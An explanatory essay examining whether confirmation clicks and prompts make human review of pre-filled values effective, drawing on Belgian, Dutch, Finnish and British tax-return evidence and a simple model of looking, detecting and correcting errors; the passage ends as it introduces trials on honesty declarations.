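# Does a confirmation click make human review effective? Evidence from pre-filled tax returns, hospital orders and AI systems

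## What a confirmation step asks of a reviewer

In the Netherlands, the tax authority fills in income tax returns in advance. The filer checks the data and corrects or completes them, and the authority then checks the submitted return, mostly by computer (Belastingdienst, 2021). Filers whose situation has not changed can usually file on a phone with the app *Aangifte Inkomstenbelasting*, where they fetch their data, look them over and, if everything is right, sign and send the return immediately.

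Filers confirm a pre-filled tax return in the same way whether they have read every line or none. Reading it matters because the tax authority checks the return partly by comparing it with figures that employers, benefit agencies, banks and mortgage lenders have already sent in. If an employer reported the wrong wage and that wage went into the return, the comparison won't reveal the error, and the filer may be the only person in the process who could notice it.

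In many other systems, software or an office also prepares a value, a form or a decision, and a person has to act before it takes effect. For example, a doctor signs an order that a computer drafted, or an official approves what an AI system recommends. Any action that the system requires at this point is a *confirmation step*. The least demanding kind is a *confirmation click*, a single click or tick with nothing to enter. A *pre-filled value* is an entry supplied in advance that stands unless the person changes it.

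Tax returns are a good place to study confirmation steps because pre-filling is now routine. According to the OECD's *Tax Administration 2025* (2025), 87.7% of the administrations surveyed pre-filled personal income tax returns in 2023, up from 78.9% in 2018. Few can fill in everything. Among those that pre-fill, 88% supply wages, 58% supply interest and only 26% supply childcare expenses. So the filer often has to notice missing entries as well as wrong ones, with nothing on the screen to show what is missing.

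### Forms of confirmation, from least work to most

At the bottom of the scale, silence counts as acceptance, as it has in Belgium since 2011. FPS Finance, the federal finance ministry, sends people with fairly simple tax affairs a "proposed simplified return" containing their data and a provisional tax calculation. According to FPS Finance's *Proposed simplified return*, recipients whose data are complete and correct "do not need to confirm or send anything." The Federal Ombudsman's *The Simplified Declaration Proposal* (2020) explains that the ministry assumes that people agree if they do not respond. Strictly speaking, this system has no confirmation step, so it is a useful zero point for the scale. FPS Finance's *Rapport annuel 2025* counts 3,954,971 proposals for the 2025 tax year, up from 2,196,541 for 2017. The OECD describes "deemed agreement" of this kind as one way taxpayers accept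 fully pre-filled returns, which a growing number of countries use.

Next are systems that require one click for the whole form. Belgium's ordinary online return is also pre-filled, but the taxpayer still has to submit it. The Federal Ombudsman's *Impôts : le Médiateur fédéral demande plus de transparence* (2020) draws this distinction because people confuse the two kinds of return. The OECD reports that companies in China can complete a corporate income tax prepayment by clicking "confirm" on an amount the system has calculated. With a single click, the user vouches for every entry on the form, and the click takes no longer for fifty entries than for five.

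A designer can also require one click per entry, so that the person has to click through each value before finishing. Van Dijk and colleagues tested this design in *How choice architecture can promote and undermine tax compliance* and found that it raised correct reporting only on pre-filled returns that overstated what the filer owed.

A *triggered prompt* appears only when an entry looks wrong. In Denmark's strict version, the online tax system automatically rejects changes that are inconsistent, highly improbable or at odds with other information the administration holds. The taxpayer must then amend the entry or contact the administration. The OECD reports more than a million activations a year, by over 500,000 taxpayers. Because these checks react only to changes, they don't catch a wrong pre-filled value that the taxpayer leaves unchanged.

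*Re-entry* requires more of the reviewer, who must type the key facts again. This is hard to do with no attention, although a reviewer can copy the facts off the screen without considering whether they are right. Hospital researchers have compared re-entry directly with a click in systems that doctors use to order tests and drugs.

The most demanding form of confirmation requires the reviewer to record a figure or judgement before seeing the system's. The system then reveals its answer, so any disagreement is visible even if the reviewer suspected nothing. However, the reviewer must do all the work that the prepared value was supposed to save.

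### Looking, detecting, correcting

Ranking the forms by effort does not tell us how many errors each will catch. For that it helps to split review into what has to happen before a wrong item comes out right:

- the person looks at the item, with probability *a*;
- having looked, the person detects the error, with probability *d*;
- having detected it, the person corrects it, with probability *c*.

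The *catch rate*, the share of wrong items that the reviewer corrects, is then the product:

catch rate = *a* × *d* × *c*

Because the terms multiply, a low value anywhere drags down the whole. The Belgian proposals supply real cases of failure at each point.

A reviewer has to look at the proposal before confirming it. Carla, a mother of three whose complaint the Federal Ombudsman describes, had received tax proposals for years. Until the 2015 tax year they listed all three children as dependants, but in 2016 they listed only one. Her two eldest had both had summer jobs, but only her son had earned too much to count as a dependant, so she lost a tax credit for a daughter who still qualified. She found out in 2020, when she heard there could be a problem and went back through her papers. Her tax varied between €1,500 and €3,400 from year to year anyway, so the total gave her little reason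 to look sooner. FPS Finance told the ombudsman it thought people had become less vigilant partly because they no longer had to sign the proposal. This is an interested party's opinion, not a measurement, but it is the effect one would expect if signing makes people look.

Detecting errors is a separate problem, which the ombudsman considered serious because many citizens were unable to check their proposal properly. The data most often missing or wrong concerned common tax advantages, such as those for mortgages, childcare, commuting and gifts, and the ministry gave few concrete examples of what to look out for. In an announcement on news.belgium.be, the ombudsman added that people lack reference points for checking the data yet remain responsible for the return. FPS Finance warns that it cannot always recognise a garage as part of the owner's home, and may therefore enter the garage's cadastral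 income (the official rental value on which Belgium bases property tax) under code 1106, which is for other real estate. The owner then pays tax on it by mistake. To notice the error, the owner has to know what belongs under that code. Omissions are no easier to spot. In 2024 the Federal Ombudsman dealt with a couple who had inherited a house and had not noticed that its cadastral income was missing from their proposal.

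The sender can also accidentally make errors harder to detect. The Brussels Times' *Nearly 4 million people in Belgium offered simplified tax returns* reports that in 2026 a technical fault left the provisional tax calculation out of about 950,000 paper proposals. The ministry said it would send them again. Until then, those recipients could see the data but not the resulting amount, which is often what makes people suspicious.

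A reviewer also has to correct errors, and a person who has seen a discrepancy can still let it stand. In the ombudsman's inquiry, FPS Finance had assigned an unmarried couple's three children to the mother, Nadia, who was unemployed. Jan, who was self-employed, listed them on his own return, as he did every year, and never looked at Nadia's proposal. When FPS Finance notified him that the children were dependent on their mother, he did not respond, because he assumed that the administration knew what was best for his family. The couple lost €2,672, and by the time they discovered the problem, the deadline for contesting the tax had passed.

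Jan's reasoning is close to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, but he was deferring to a government office as much as to a computer. People who accept a pre-filled figure may be trusting the software, the institution behind it, or both, and it is hard to tell which.

Correcting a proposal also takes effort, while under a silence rule accepting it takes none. Belgian recipients who want changes must log in or return a paper form by the dates in FPS Finance's *Tax return 2026* (2026), and The Brussels Times adds that they can make changes only once. Login trouble led the ministry to move the online deadline from 15 to 19 July, according to FPS Finance's *Prolongation du délai de dépôt de la déclaration* (2026). That trouble could have hindered only recipients who wanted a correction, because those content with the proposal had no need to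 log in.

A confirmation click mainly affects *a*, because it puts the item in front of the reviewer and briefly interrupts them. It gives them no new information about whether the item is right, so there is little reason to expect *d* to rise, and correcting an error takes as much work as before. A signature might raise *c* a little if people dislike vouching for something they know to be false. A triggered prompt can also raise *d*, because it points to the suspicious entry. Having reviewers answer before they see the proposed answer changes the task more, because comparing the two answers reveals many of the errors.

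As an example with invented numbers, suppose a reviewer receives 1,000 items, of which 50 are wrong. The reviewer looks at 40% of the items, detects 70% of the errors in those items, and corrects 90% of the errors detected. On average, the reviewer corrects 50 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 12.6 errors, or about 25% of them. If a new confirmation click raises the share of items looked at to 60% and the other rates stay the same, the average rises to 18.9 errors.

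If correcting is laborious, or the errors benefit the reviewer, *c* might be only 0.3. The same click, with the same effect on looking, then raises the number of corrections from 4.2 to 6.3. The catch rate rises by half in both cases, but the click adds 6.3 corrections when *c* is 0.9 and 2.1 when it is 0.3. Even if the click made the reviewer look at every item, the catch rate could not exceed *d* × *c*, which is 63% when *c* is 0.9 and 21% when it is 0.3.

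The example probably overstates the benefit of the click, because it holds *d* at 0.7 throughout. Someone who looks only because a confirmation box appeared may look less closely than someone who chose to look. In that case, *d* falls as *a* rises, and the gain is smaller.

### Why the catch rate is not enough

A reviewer who changed every item would leave no original error untouched, but would also spoil the correct items. The catch rate should therefore be reported with a figure for *false corrections*, changes that make a correct item wrong. A Danish example shows why these are hard to rule out. The OECD reports a difference of nearly DKK 1.1 billion, about €150 million, between the submissions that the Danish tax system first rejected and the same taxpayers' latest assessments. It adds that few of the people blocked, for example over the size of a deduction, go on to contact the administration,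 and infers that the burden is minimal. That may be right, but a taxpayer who gave up a legitimate but unusual deduction would also have made no contact, and that deduction would count towards the DKK 1.1 billion.

The effect is easy to add to the invented example. Let *f* be the chance that a reviewer who looks at a correct item spoils it. There are 950 correct items, and the reviewer cannot know in advance which ones they are, so *a* applies to them as well. The net improvement is:

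*a* × (50 × *d* × *c* − 950 × *f*)

When reviewers look more often, both terms increase in proportion. With *c* at 0.9, the review does more good than harm as long as *f* stays below about 3.3%. With *c* at 0.3, the limit is about 1.1%, and above that a click that makes people look more often makes the file worse. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, which they rarely are.

Time is the remaining cost. Suppose each look takes 30 seconds and *f* is 1%:

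| Looks at items (*a*) | Corrects detected errors (*c*) | Errors corrected, of 50 | False corrections | Time spent looking | Clicks recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 12.6 | 3.8 | 3 h 20 min | 1,000 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 18.9 | 5.7 | 5 h | 1,000 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3 h 20 min | 1,000 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 6.3 | 5.7 | 5 h | 1,000 |

The extra 100 minutes cost about 16 minutes per additional error corrected when *c* is 0.9, and about 48 minutes when it is 0.3. (Keeping *f* at 1% in the lower rows is a simplification, since people who find changes laborious will probably spoil fewer correct items too.)

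The last column is the same in every row. If the system requires a click to proceed, 1,000 items produce 1,000 clicks whatever the reviewer does, so the count doesn't show how many errors the reviewer caught, how many items they spoiled or how much time they spent.

Counting changes is better than counting clicks, but it still doesn't show what share of errors reviewers catch. Belga News Agency's *Government continues streamlining process of tax returns* reports that 93% of recipients accepted the Belgian proposal without changes in 2025. That could mean that nearly all the proposals were right, or that hardly anyone checked them. Suppose every change made by the other 7% corrected an error. If 10% of proposals contained an error, recipients caught 70% of the errors, but if 28% did, they caught only 25%. An independent count of the errors is needed to tell which is closer to the truth.

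The older Belgian figures have the same weakness. The Federal Ombudsman lists a correction rate of 5.21% for 2017 and 11.87% for 2018. People may have become more careful, or there may have been more to correct. The number of proposals rose from about 2.2 million to 3.0 million between those years, during a decade in which the ministry was extending the scheme to people with more complicated taxes.

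The far end is *nominal review*, which is recorded as done but had little chance of changing the outcome. In the invented example, the log shows 1,000 confirmations even if the reviewer looks at only one item in twenty. That reviewer, if otherwise as able and willing as the one in the top row, corrects between one and two of the 50 errors.

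## The Dutch experiment with pre-filled tax returns

Nobody can calculate a catch rate for Belgium's proposals without a count of the errors in them. Researchers who write the returns themselves can calculate one, because they know the right answer on every line. Van Dijk, Goslinga, Terwel and van Dijk took this approach in an experiment published in the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Economics* in 2020.

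Participants in the experiment were asked to report the correct liabilities on four types of tax return. One type already showed the correct amounts, one was blank, one showed amounts that were too high and one showed amounts that were too low. Some participants also had to confirm the accuracy of each liability they reported. The outcome was *compliance*, which here means reporting the correct liability, so a participant who overpaid by mistake failed to comply, just like one who cheated. The results below come from the study's published summary, which gives their order but no sample size, percentages or effect sizes.

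| Amounts on the return | Rank in compliance | What a participant had to do to comply | Did confirmation raise compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Highest | Leave them alone | No |
| Blank | Second | Enter them | No |
| Too high | Third | Lower them | Yes |
| Too low | Lowest | Raise them | No |

Oddly, the returns with excessive amounts did worse than the blank ones. Some participants left those amounts uncorrected at their own expense, which they would not have done if they had read every line and cared only about paying as little as possible.

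### Defaults and moral costs

Van Dijk and colleagues conclude that defaults and morality are both pivotal to how pre-filling affects compliance. A pre-filled value is a default, and people tend to stay with defaults. People also feel discomfort when they act wrongly. *Nudges, Boosts, and Sludge* (Alm, Burgstaller, Domi et al., 2023), a review of research on tax compliance, traces one kind of this discomfort to departing from one's own moral standard.

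The two ideas can explain the ranking, although the steps here are an inference. On a correct return, the default is the true figure, and a cheat has to replace it with a false one. A blank return has no default, but understating still means typing something false. When the pre-filled amounts are too high, the default steers participants towards a wrong figure, but they have a financial reason to correct it. When the amounts are too low, participants gain by keeping the default, and leaving somebody else's mistake in place probably feels less wrong than entering a false figure themselves.

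An experiment outside tax administration supports that last step. In the study, described in the University of Toronto's *Want honesty?* (2015), Nina Mazar and Scott Hawkins gave participants a financial reason to answer falsely. Participants cheated most when a wrong answer that paid more appeared automatically and they only had to leave it in place. They hardly cheated when the honest answer was already there and they had to override it to cheat.

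Other tax experiments agree more on what came last in the Dutch ranking than on what came first. Fochmann, Mueller and Overesch (2021), in *Less cheating?*, also found that correct pre-filling raised compliance. But Fonseca and Grimshaw (2015), who tested British taxpayers, found that correct pre-filling had no effect and that incorrect pre-filling reduced compliance.

### What confirmation could change on each return

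If a return is pre-filled correctly, a participant who confirms it without looking still reports the right amount. Confirmation could help only by deterring participants who were about to lower a correct figure, and it could do harm by making nervous participants doubt a correct figure. Compliance was already highest on these returns, so it had less room to improve than on the others.

On a blank return, participants had to fill in every amount themselves, which already made them attend to each line. Asking them to confirm their entries might still have led them to notice a typing error or reconsider an understated amount, but if it did, this did not happen often enough to raise compliance.

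On a return with excessive amounts, a participant who notices the error has a financial reason to correct it and no moral reason not to. In the earlier formula, *c* should therefore be high, so the main obstacles are not looking (*a*) and not detecting (*d*). A prompt that makes people look should then help, and confirmation did help. This fits the idea that confirmation works through attention but doesn't prove it, because some participants may have noticed the error anyway and corrected it only when they had to vouch for the amount.

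The returns with amounts that were too low are harder to explain. Compliance did not rise, even though confirmation turned a silent omission into an explicit false statement, which one might expect to feel more dishonest. Perhaps the participants who left those amounts alone had already noticed the error, so a prompt to check gave them no new information. Mazar and Hawkins's *Want honesty?* gives this explanation some support, because participants who cheated responded more slowly than those who did not, which suggests that they were struggling with the choice. Confirmation may also have led some people to notice the error, but they then kept the money. Both explanations are part of a wider theory of why people check less when an error favours them.

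Chance could also hide an effect. In the earlier invented example, the same click raises the catch rate from 25.2% to 37.8% when *c* is 0.9, but only from 8.4% to 12.6% when *c* is 0.3. Suppose an experiment gives each participant one wrong entry and compares a group that must click with a group that need not. It would need about 210 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the larger rise at the usual 5% significance level, and about 830 per group for the smaller rise. A study of a few hundred people could therefore detect an effect only for overstated returns, even if confirmation made people look equally often at both kinds.

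Some newer evidence also suggests that a prompt can make people more honest when honesty costs them money. In *Nudging tax compliance* (Di Bartolomeo, Fedeli and Papa, 2026), 192 participants declared an income in each of 32 rounds. In some rounds, a random half received a reminder that contained no new information, and everyone knew that the chance of an audit was 50% with or without it. The reminder lowered the probability of evasion by about 16 percentage points, although those who still evaded hid about as much as before.

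Timing may explain the difference between the two results. The reminder reached people before they decided what to declare, while the Dutch participants confirmed amounts they were already reporting. Neither experiment tested this directly. The pre-filled value seems a weaker explanation. A Dutch participant could leave an understated figure unchanged, whereas participants in the reminder experiment had to choose what to declare. But participants also supplied their own amounts on the blank Dutch return, and confirmation did not help there either.

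### More correct returns, less correct revenue

If confirmation corrects errors in only one direction, it can make more returns right and the total more wrong. Take 100 returns that each overstate the tax by €200 and 100 that each understate it by €200, and suppose that filers correct 50 of the overstated returns and 30 of the understated ones. The remaining errors leave the treasury €4,000 short. Now add a confirmation step that raises the corrections on overstated returns to 65 and changes nothing else. The number of correct returns rises from 80 to 95, but the shortfall grows to €7,000. (The numbers are invented, and only the direction of the effect comes from the experiment.)

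Filers did not owe the extra €3,000, and a tax authority should want them to keep it, so this result is not an argument against confirmation. But an authority cannot expect a confirmation step to recover the tax it loses when pre-filled values are too low. It would do better to get those values right before sending the return. Van Dijk and colleagues also advise care with pre-filling, because incorrect values can undermine compliance.

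The result also bears on a proposal by Dutch officials, including Sjoerd Goslinga, who worked on the experiment. In *Door gedragseconomische inzichten kunnen we belastingen leuker maken*, an article on making taxes more pleasant, Pietersma, Harms and colleagues suggest a deliberately high default for self-employed people's provisional tax assessments, such as last year's income plus 20%. People could still adjust the default, which is meant to stop them from underestimating their income and facing a large bill later. In the experiment, however, people complied less when the pre-filled amount was too high than when the form was blank, so some of the self-employed would probably leave the estimate alone and pay too much for a while. Asking people to confirm each entry seems most likely to help with this kind of value.

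### From the laboratory to other reviewers

Pietersma and colleagues describe the study as a laboratory experiment. Participants reported simulated liabilities, and the task gave them the information they needed to get the amounts right, because otherwise no answer could have counted as correct. A Belgian homeowner has less to go on and has to know which code a garage belongs under, so confirmation could have a smaller effect on real overstated returns.

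The participants also acted as taxpayers filing their own returns, whereas a doctor who signs a drafted order or an official who approves a benefit decision normally gains nothing from an error in the amount. The experiment doesn't show whether such reviewers would treat amounts that are too high and too low alike, or whether another incentive, such as saving time by agreeing, would influence them instead.

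Finally, the participants confirmed each liability separately. Pietersma and colleagues report that the Dutch tax authority's campaigns tell filers their data are ready and ask them to check. However, filers who use the authority's app sign once for the whole return, and the experiment does not show that a single signature would have the same benefit.

### What pre-filling changed among Finnish taxpayers

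Between 1995 and 2004, Finland's tax authority ran an experiment with real returns. Some taxpayers received a pre-filled "tax proposal", and the rest had to complete a full return as before. The proposals went out in late May, and recipients had until mid-June to send corrections. If they sent none, the proposal took effect, as in Belgium.

*Prefilled income tax returns and tax compliance* (Kotakorpi and Laamanen, 2016) uses differences in how the scheme spread across municipalities. Local tax offices applied different selection rules, so two people with similar incomes and deductions could receive different forms because of where they lived. The researchers paired people who first received a proposal in 1995, 1996 or 1997 with similar people elsewhere who did not, and compared the year-to-year changes in what they reported. Employers and other third parties sent the authority the same information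 about both groups. The researchers found no effect when they repeated the analysis as if the proposals had arrived a year earlier, which makes it less likely that the groups' reporting was already diverging.

| Item | On the proposal? | Share reporting it the year before | Effect of receiving a proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay from main and second jobs | Yes | Not given | No detectable change |
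| Mortgage interest deduction (1997) | Yes | 21.5% | Up about 5 points |
| Other deductions, such as commuting costs | No | About 44% | Down 12.6 points |
| Other earned income and capital income | No | 9.4% | Down 1.3 points |

People reported more of what was already on the form and less of what was missing from it. The largest change was in deductions missing from the form. People claimed on average about 470 markka less of these (roughly €138 in 2013 terms), which raised their tax.

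Small claims account for most of this. Above 7,000 markka, Kotakorpi and Laamanen found no significant fall in claims for these deductions. They attribute the pattern mainly to the fixed effort of filing. People have to study the rules and the form before correcting anything, and for a small deduction that isn't worth the effort. Some may also never have learned that the deduction existed.

The researchers considered whether the proposals had instead frightened people out of making false claims, but the results did not fit that explanation. Frightened people would probably drop their largest claims first, since those are the most likely to attract an auditor, and declare more of their other income. The claims that disappeared were small, and fewer people declared other income.

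Confirmation may help less with real overstated returns than it did in the Dutch experiment. Lowering an excessive amount in a laboratory probably takes a few keystrokes, but people in Finland left forms uncorrected, even though this cost them money, because correcting them took work.

Kotakorpi and Laamanen found no effect on total tax paid, and they treat this as a point in favour of pre-filling, since it also saves filing costs. Their estimate is a rise of 43 markka per person with a standard error of 171, which is consistent with anything from a fall of about 290 to a rise of about 380. Even an unchanged total would not mean that individual returns were right, because a forgotten deduction and a forgotten source of income can cancel out. A catch rate can't be calculated from the tax records, because they show what people reported and, for deductions, what the authority approved, but not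 what people owed.

The Finnish experiment also did not vary confirmation on its own. People who received a pre-filled proposal could accept it by doing nothing, while people without one had to file a complete return. The proposal therefore both put amounts on the form and removed the duty to send it back. Some of the lost deductions may be due to the second change, but we can't tell how many because no group received the same pre-filled form and had to confirm it.

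## Tick boxes and warnings on British and other tax forms

Isolating the effect of a confirmation step takes an experiment in which everyone gets the same wrong figure and only the confirmation step differs. Fonseca and Grimshaw, in *Do Behavioral Nudges in Prepopulated Tax Forms Affect Compliance?* (2017), ran one with 554 taxpayers in the United Kingdom. (Fonseca and Grimshaw's 2015 working paper is an earlier version of the same study.)

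The participants came from a market research company's panel, and about a third were self-employed. Each played a fictitious taxpayer who had two contracts, worth 25,200 and 27,100 units, plus rent from a flat and some expenses. They completed an online tax return and were paid 50p for every 1,000 units of income left after tax and fines. On average they earned £29.62.

The tax rate was 40%. A computer audited some returns at random, and anyone it caught underpaying owed a penalty of 50% of the unpaid tax. The chance of an audit was 3.3%, 6.6% or 10%, and it rose as the declared amount fell. Participants knew only that the chance depended on what they declared and could not exceed 10%.

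The researchers randomly assigned participants to seven versions of the form, about 80 to each. The versions differed in one field, self-employment income, where the correct value was 52,300. One version left it blank, one showed the correct total, one counted a contract twice and one omitted a contract. The other three also omitted a contract but added a prompt. Each pre-filled form listed the contracts in the tax authority's database, so anyone who compared the list with the taxpayer's profile could see what was missing.

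### How much the omission was worth

Suppose the form omits the smaller contract. A participant who lets this stand declares 25,200 units too little:

tax saved = 0.4 × 25,200 = 10,080

If an audit follows, the participant has to pay that tax after all, plus a penalty of half as much again. At the highest possible audit chance:

expected cost = 0.1 × (10,080 + 5,040) = 1,512

Leaving the error in place was therefore worth at least 8,568 units on average, or about £4.28. The actual chance of an audit for someone who omitted only this contract was 6.6%, which lowers the expected cost to about 1,000 units. The omission would lose money on average only if the chance of an audit exceeded two-thirds.

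Fonseca and Grimshaw set these rates so that underreporting was the best choice for someone who cared only about money and was indifferent to risk. A prompt on this form therefore had to overcome a financial motive to underreport as well as a failure to check the form.

### Results without a prompt

On the blank form, just over two-thirds of participants reported every verifiable amount correctly, even though cheating paid. (The researchers excluded one expense that depended on the participant's own roll of a die, because they could not check it.)

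Correct pre-filling raised the share of participants with the right value in the self-employment field from 75% to 99%. The share with a fully correct return rose much less, to 73%, because some participants still understated other income or inflated expenses. This smaller rise could easily be due to chance, since differences under about 20 percentage points can't be reliably detected in groups of this size. Average declared liability, here meaning taxable income after expenses, rose from 58,629 to 61,936 units (p = .040).

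When the pre-filled value was too high, 35 people, or 40% of the group, overpaid. Of these, 28 left the value unchanged, which cost them at least £5 each. They took 139 seconds on average, about as long as people who complied when the pre-filled value was correct. The seven who changed the value and still overpaid took 274 seconds. The 28 had nothing to gain by leaving the error in place, so they had probably either missed it or trusted the authority's figure over the profile. The Dutch experiment suggests that confirmation would have helped them, but Fonseca and Grimshaw added no prompts to this form.

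On the form that omitted a contract, 43 people declared too little. Only 15 of them accepted the low value and were honest everywhere else. The others understated something else as well, or changed the pre-filled value and still underdeclared. Fonseca and Grimshaw suggest that some participants took the mistake as a sign that the tax authority was incompetent and saw a chance to evade more.

This split limits what a reminder to check the return could achieve. Even if all 15 had overlooked the missing contract, correcting their returns would have raised the compliant share from roughly 46% to 65%, and the others who did not comply would still have needed a reason to be honest.

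### Three prompts for the same wrong figure

The simplest prompt locked the pre-filled field until participants ticked a box. They had to tick it again to confirm a new value, but they could accept a wrong value without ticking it.

Another version always displayed a warning that most people in the participant's circumstances entered more than 40,000 and that lower values were more likely to lead to an audit. Participants had to tick a box to proceed, whatever they had entered. The last version used the same warning and box as a triggered prompt, shown only if the participant filed less than 40,000.

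Fonseca and Grimshaw show the compliant shares in a chart without exact figures. The percentages below are calculations from their regression coefficients. (The printed table lacks a minus sign for the triggered warning, but the paper's other tests imply one.)

| Prompt on the too-low form | Ticks needed to keep the wrong value | Ticks needed to correct it | Share complying (calculated) | Average declared liability |
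|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 46% | 49,456 |
| Locked field | 0 | 2 | 30% | 44,547 |
| Warning always shown | 1 | 1 | 46% | 52,190 |
| Triggered warning | 1 | 0 | 57% | 55,660 |

The lock reduced the compliant share by about 16 points (p = .049) and also reduced declared liability (p = .047). Both results only just pass the usual 5% threshold, in a study that made many comparisons, so the size of the harm is uncertain. The lock also had little chance of helping here, because the value it protected was always wrong.

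The warning that always appeared had no detectable effect on either measure. The 95% confidence interval for its effect on the share complying runs from a decrease of roughly 15 percentage points to an increase of roughly 15, so the experiment rules out a large effect but not a moderate one.

The triggered warning raised average declared liability by 6,204 units (p = .023), about two-thirds of the gap between the too-low form and the blank one. The share of people who complied was about 11 percentage points higher than with no prompt, but not significantly so (p = .20). The study would have needed more than 300 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size, so this result does not show that the warning left the number of compliant people unchanged.

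Declared liability could also rise without more returns being correct. The warning's threshold of 40,000 was below the true value of 52,300, so a participant could enter 40,000, avoid the warning and still hide 12,300 units. Fonseca and Grimshaw could not tell whether the increase came from people who would otherwise have accepted the default or from deliberate evaders who became more cautious.

The researchers compared each warning with the form that had no prompt, so their results don't show that a triggered warning works better than one that is always there. The two warnings' averages differed by only 3,470 units. One warning's effect can be statistically significant and the other's not, even when the two effects differ little.

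The result also does not show that the tick itself mattered, because the warning mentioned audits and what other people declared as well. Fonseca and Grimshaw add that the message was tailored to this one profile and that a tax authority would find it hard to do the same for real taxpayers.

The prompts also slowed compliant participants. Compared with compliant participants who saw no prompt, they took 56 seconds longer with the locked field, over 90 seconds longer with the permanent warning and 45 seconds longer with the triggered warning. The median time for the whole filing task was 155 seconds. The locked field and the permanent warning did not significantly slow participants who underdeclared, and the triggered warning had only a limited effect on their time.

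### Guarding acceptance or guarding correction

The tick counts in the table may explain the differences in compliance. Compliance was lowest where correcting the value took more ticks than keeping it, and highest where correcting it took fewer. With only four groups and such noisy differences, the pattern could be partly luck, but it makes sense because even a little extra effort discourages people from choosing an option.

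A tick box can *guard acceptance*, where the reviewer must act before a prepared value can stand, or *guard correction*, where the reviewer must act before changing the value. Both may look like the same safeguard on screen, with a box to tick and a sentence about confirming. In the earlier formula, guarding acceptance can raise *a* (looking), while guarding correction lowers *c* (correcting).

The Dutch confirmation step applied to every liability that participants reported, including those they had not changed, so accepting an entry also required confirmation. A system that demands a written reason for every change, but none for agreement, makes correcting an entry more work than accepting it. This encourages people to leave entries alone, even though its designers may see it as a way to make them review more carefully.

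Making corrections harder can still be sensible, because it also discourages false corrections. If a lock deters a third of all changes, good and bad alike, reviewers correct a third fewer errors and spoil a third fewer correct items. Again treating all errors as equally serious, the lock improves the file only if reviewers were spoiling more items than they were fixing. In the invented example with 50 errors among 1,000 items, that happens when *f*, the chance of spoiling a correct item, is above about 3.3%. Below that, the lock makes the file worse.

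### When mistakes cost the filer money

In the British experiment, a wrong return could result from either dishonesty or inattention. Fonseca, Grimshaw and Kotsogiannis (2018), in *An experimental investigation of the use of nudges embedded in tax filing*, removed the reward for dishonesty. They gave 555 UK residents a list of 16 expenses belonging to the owner of a solar panel company. Participants had to sort each expense into a tax category and enter the amount the owner could claim. Each participant started with £10 and lost 50p or £1 for each mistake, down to a minimum of £3, so they lost as much for claiming too much as for claiming too little.

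After submitting the return, participants saw a feedback page with one button to go back and another to confirm. For one group, the page contained nothing else, so it served only as a confirmation step. Another group also saw up to four triggered prompts, which the software selected by comparing the participant's category totals with the correct ones.

| | Plain confirmation page (80 people) | Page with triggered prompts (76 people) |
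|---|---|---|
| Resubmitted the return | 7.5% | 77.6% |
| Altered a value | 3.8% | 61.8% |
| Average gain in correct values | 0.05 | 1.07 |

Only three of the 80 people who saw the plain page changed anything, although participants across the experiment had miscategorised more than three of the 16 expenses on average. Every group had to confirm, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the page, but any corrections the page prompted must have been few.

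Confirmation did help people in the Dutch experiment who stood to gain from a correction, but the task there was different. The Dutch participants were checking amounts that someone else had filled in, whereas the Exeter participants had just made their own choices, and many did not know the tax rules well enough to see what was wrong. If they thought a charity donation counted as a business expense, a second look would probably not have changed their minds. They had trouble detecting errors (*d*), and a plain confirmation step does little to improve that.

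Triggered prompts helped people detect errors, but most errors remained. Among people who had put each item in the wrong category, 35% corrected the cost of fitting a kitchen at work, 27.5% the purchase of a van, 25.6% the charity donation and 17.3% the solar panel tools. Nobody corrected any of these four items on the plain page.

The prompts also led to false corrections. The owner could claim part of the fuel for his car because he used it for business as well as commuting. With prompts, 12.3% of participants changed this item from the right category to a wrong one, compared with none on the plain page. Most of them dropped the claim instead of adjusting the amount. A real taxpayer who did this would pay too much tax, and a tax authority that looked only at revenue might count that as a success.

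Other groups saw a fixed prompt regardless of what they had entered. One prompt warned about misuse of the category "Other business expenses". Of the 80 people who saw it on the simpler version of the form, 45 had made this kind of error and 35 had not. Compared with similar people who saw no prompt, the 45 put about 0.42 more items in the right category on average, and the 35 put about 0.35 fewer. Across all 80, the average gain was less than a tenth of an item. The evidence that the prompt harmed people who had not made the error weakened when the researchers excluded those who had done very badly at first.

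On those estimates, the prompt does more good than harm only if at least 45% of the people who see it have made the error. Few warnings on real tax forms would meet that condition if shown to every filer, because most filers would have nothing to correct. A prompt that appears only when a rule flags a likely error can meet it, if the rule is accurate enough.

The wording of the prompts also mattered. A prompt about the cost of goods gave "claiming for tools" as a common error but did not say where tools belonged. It led many people to change their returns, but not to a significant number of corrections, and some just replaced one wrong category with another. Participants asked for more specific advice. The software showed prompts only once, so seeing none after resubmitting did not mean that the return was now right, though several participants wondered whether it did.

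HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, funded this research and has its own programme of digital prompts. HMRC says these prompts can appear when someone enters an incorrect figure, link to guidance and reassure people who are completing the form accurately. Reassurance could answer the question those participants raised, but it could also discourage people from looking for errors that the software has missed.

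### Honesty declarations on real returns

Some tax authorities have tried asking filers to promise to be truthful before they enter anything. The idea drew heavily on a 2012 *PNAS* paper by Shu and colleagues, which reported that people were more honest if they signed a statement of truthfulness at the top of a form rather than the bottom. In its insurance study, customers who signed at the top reported driving about 10% more miles.

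*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports six studies, with 5,794 participants in all, that did not reproduce the 2012 paper's effect. Five of the researchers had also worked on the 2012 paper. One study repeated an original laboratory experiment with 1,235 people instead of 101. The original had found a difference of about one standard deviation in the performance that people claimed. The repetition found almost none, though a study of its size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations. The team also found that the odometer readings of the two groups of insurance customers had differed by some 15,000 miles before the study began, which suggests that the random assignment had failed. *PNAS* retracted the 2012 paper in 2021.

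Kristal and colleagues tested where the signature should go. They say they lack the evidence to tell whether signing is better than not signing at all, a comparison more relevant to confirmation steps. Two trials with real tax returns give more direct evidence on it.

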